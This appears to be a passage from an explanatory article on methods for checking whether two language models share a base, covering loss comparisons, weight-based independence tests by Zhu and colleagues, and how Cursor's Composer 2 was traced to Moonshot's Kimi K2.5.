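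Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 225. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the second's cuts it into 230, the average penalties per token are 0.90 and 0.98. The second model looks worse only because its tokens are longer. Cursor avoided this problem by adding up the penalties over the same text without dividing by the number of tokens.

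According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also says OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. If loss varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 2, a test of 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.02, about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a year before 2026. Comparing two models on the same text is more precise, because tokens that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

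Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined this with 19 open reasoning models, using scores that don't depend on the tokenizer. Results on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly. The choice of code therefore matters less for a broad trend than the objection suggests, but this doesn't make the test better at distinguishing two closely related bases.

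Ivanov also found that newer finished models were more capable than older ones whose bases had the same loss. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models. Better post-training probably explains much of this gain, although newer models may also differ in their mid-training data.

Outsiders can't make up for missing published figures by measuring a finished assistant's loss, because post-training changes the assistant's probabilities enough that its loss on ordinary text no longer matches its base's. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be very capable.

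### Comparing open weights

If both models' weights are public, an outsider can first check whether the files are identical. If they aren't, the outsider can subtract one set of weights from the other, layer by layer. Small differences everywhere suggest a common ancestor, but it isn't obvious how small they have to be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which some related models were further apart than unrelated ones. Its tests therefore compare the similarity between two models with what chance would produce.

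The tests exploit the arbitrary order of hidden units in a neural network. Each layer contains thousands of these units, which are small calculations with their own incoming and outgoing weights. If someone swaps unit 12 with unit 700 and moves their connections too, the model produces exactly the same output.

The random numbers used to initialize a model largely determine which unit ends up with which function. A second model initialized with different random numbers will have those functions in different units, even if it trains on the same data. Fine-tuning and continued pretraining mostly leave each unit's function unchanged. So if each unit in one model closely resembles the unit in the same position in another, the models almost certainly share an ancestor.

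To test this for one layer, Zhu and colleagues represent each unit by a list of numbers, such as its incoming weights. They compare a unit $u$ from the first model with a unit $v$ from the second by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A program pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle. If they are related, it mostly pairs each unit with the one that has the same number.

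With only 10 units, a random shuffle would put all of them in the right order about once in 3.6 million tries. The test measures the order with a rank correlation and converts it into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would produce a pairing at least this orderly. It then combines the p-values from all the layers. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, which would be unremarkable for a single layer, the combined p-value would be about one in 60 million.

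The group tried this on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the first Llama, which Meta trained separately, than to those of Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether two assistants share a base by comparing how they write.

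The weight tests still identified Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. Because the tests are this sensitive, they are poor at finding hidden steps. The p-values for Llemma and for Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2, were both too small for the computer to represent, so they don't distinguish a short course of fine-tuning from hundreds of billions of tokens of continued pretraining. Llemma's p-value also doesn't show that it descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama.

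The size of the difference between two sets of weights gives only a weak hint of continued pretraining. In Composer 2's reinforcement learning, each step changed the trillion-weight model so little that the compressed changes took up only a few gigabytes. An unusually large difference between an open base and its assistant might therefore point to continued pretraining, but many small steps or a high learning rate can also produce a large difference.

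The group defines two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if they trained on the same data or one trained on the other's answers. To check that similar training doesn't cause false alarms, the group trained two models on the same dataset from different starting weights, for up to 18 billion tokens each, and the tests found no relation. The tests would also miss a resemblance in character that one model acquired by training on another's output.

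A developer could hide a model's origin from the simple test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which wouldn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which pairs one model's units with the other's twice, using a different set of incoming weights each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. This test still detected descent when they retrained any one of the model's 32 blocks of hidden units from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

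### How Composer 2 was traced to Kimi K2.5

Nobody outside Cursor could run these tests on Composer 2, because its weights aren't public. Cursor's March 2026 launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, and accounts differ on how a developer identified the base. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that the developer, Fynn, found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in responses from Cursor's API. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy, the developer recognized Kimi's tokenizer within 24 hours.

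A matching tokenizer is weaker evidence of a shared base model than an internal model name that includes "Kimi K2.5". An outsider can often recognize a tokenizer by sending chosen strings and checking how many tokens the service counts, but unrelated models can use the same tokenizer. The gpt-oss tokenizer, for instance, extends the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. A competitor's tokenizer in a supposedly in-house model is more suspicious, though a company could legitimately borrow an open tokenizer and train its own model from scratch.

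Moonshot confirmed on 20 March that Cursor had built on its model, saying it was proud "to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Moonshot also mentioned Cursor's continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and said that Cursor had access to the model through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

Cursor's own account, Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, also names Kimi K2.5 as the open base and describes the same two stages of further training. Particle.news reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post omitted the base model and promised to be clearer about the origin of future models.

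No outsider had detected the continued pretraining. An identifier or a tokenizer can point to Kimi K2.5 as the ancestor, but neither reveals what Cursor did next. If Cursor had said only that it had applied reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5, every public clue would have fit that account.

Cursor's disclosure still leaves gaps. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, estimated that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor, according to Particle.news. His estimate doesn't show how Cursor's share divides between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. The technical report doesn't give the share of each kind of data or the number of tokens. It does describe rewards for communication and coding style that Cursor added during reinforcement learning, which are a good reason to credit some of Composer 2's manner to post-training.

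It is also unclear which checkpoint Cursor started from. Digital Applied quotes the launch text for Composer 2.5, the next version, as saying it uses "the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2", namely Kimi K2.5. Moonshot has published only the finished K2.5 assistant. If Cursor meant those public weights, both Composer models started from a model that Moonshot had already post-trained, and "base model" in Cursor's report doesn't mean a model trained only to predict text.

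Even a truthful "same base" claim about Composer 2.5 and Composer 2 doesn't establish whether Composer 2.5 reuses Composer 2's continued pretraining or had a different course of it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. Until Cursor says which it is, a difference in manner between the two models can't be attributed to post-training alone.

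### What each test misses, and what developers could publish

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Later knowledge cutoff | someone added newer data | whether the base is new or updated |
| Same knowledge cutoff | the two models may share data | separate runs, and extra training without recent facts |
| Price | roughly how large the model is | any further training |
| Tokenizer | a mismatch makes a shared base less likely | unrelated models that use the same tokenizer |
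| Base-model loss | a clear difference means different checkpoints | different bases with equal scores, and small amounts of text about conduct |
| Statistical tests on open weights | whether two models share an ancestor | how much training came later, and on what data |
| Leaked internal names | the likely ancestor | everything that happened after it |

These tests don't cover what surrounds the model either, such as the system prompt. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI introduced by changing the system prompt. Users might have noticed the new personality, but a test of the base model would not have detected the change.

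Developers could answer most of these questions without releasing any weights. One useful tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anything in the file changes. If two assistants' starting checkpoints have the same hash, they had the same base when post-training began, and an auditor with access to the files could confirm it. A developer that wants others to be able to check a "same base" claim could publish:

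- the hash of the checkpoint from which each assistant's post-training began
- every training step between the last checkpoint the assistants share and the start of post-training, including any averaging of weights
- the number of tokens, the learning rates, and the kinds and order of data in each of those steps
- how much of that data describes how an AI behaves or comes from other assistants
- the system prompt and safeguards in each product at the time of the comparison
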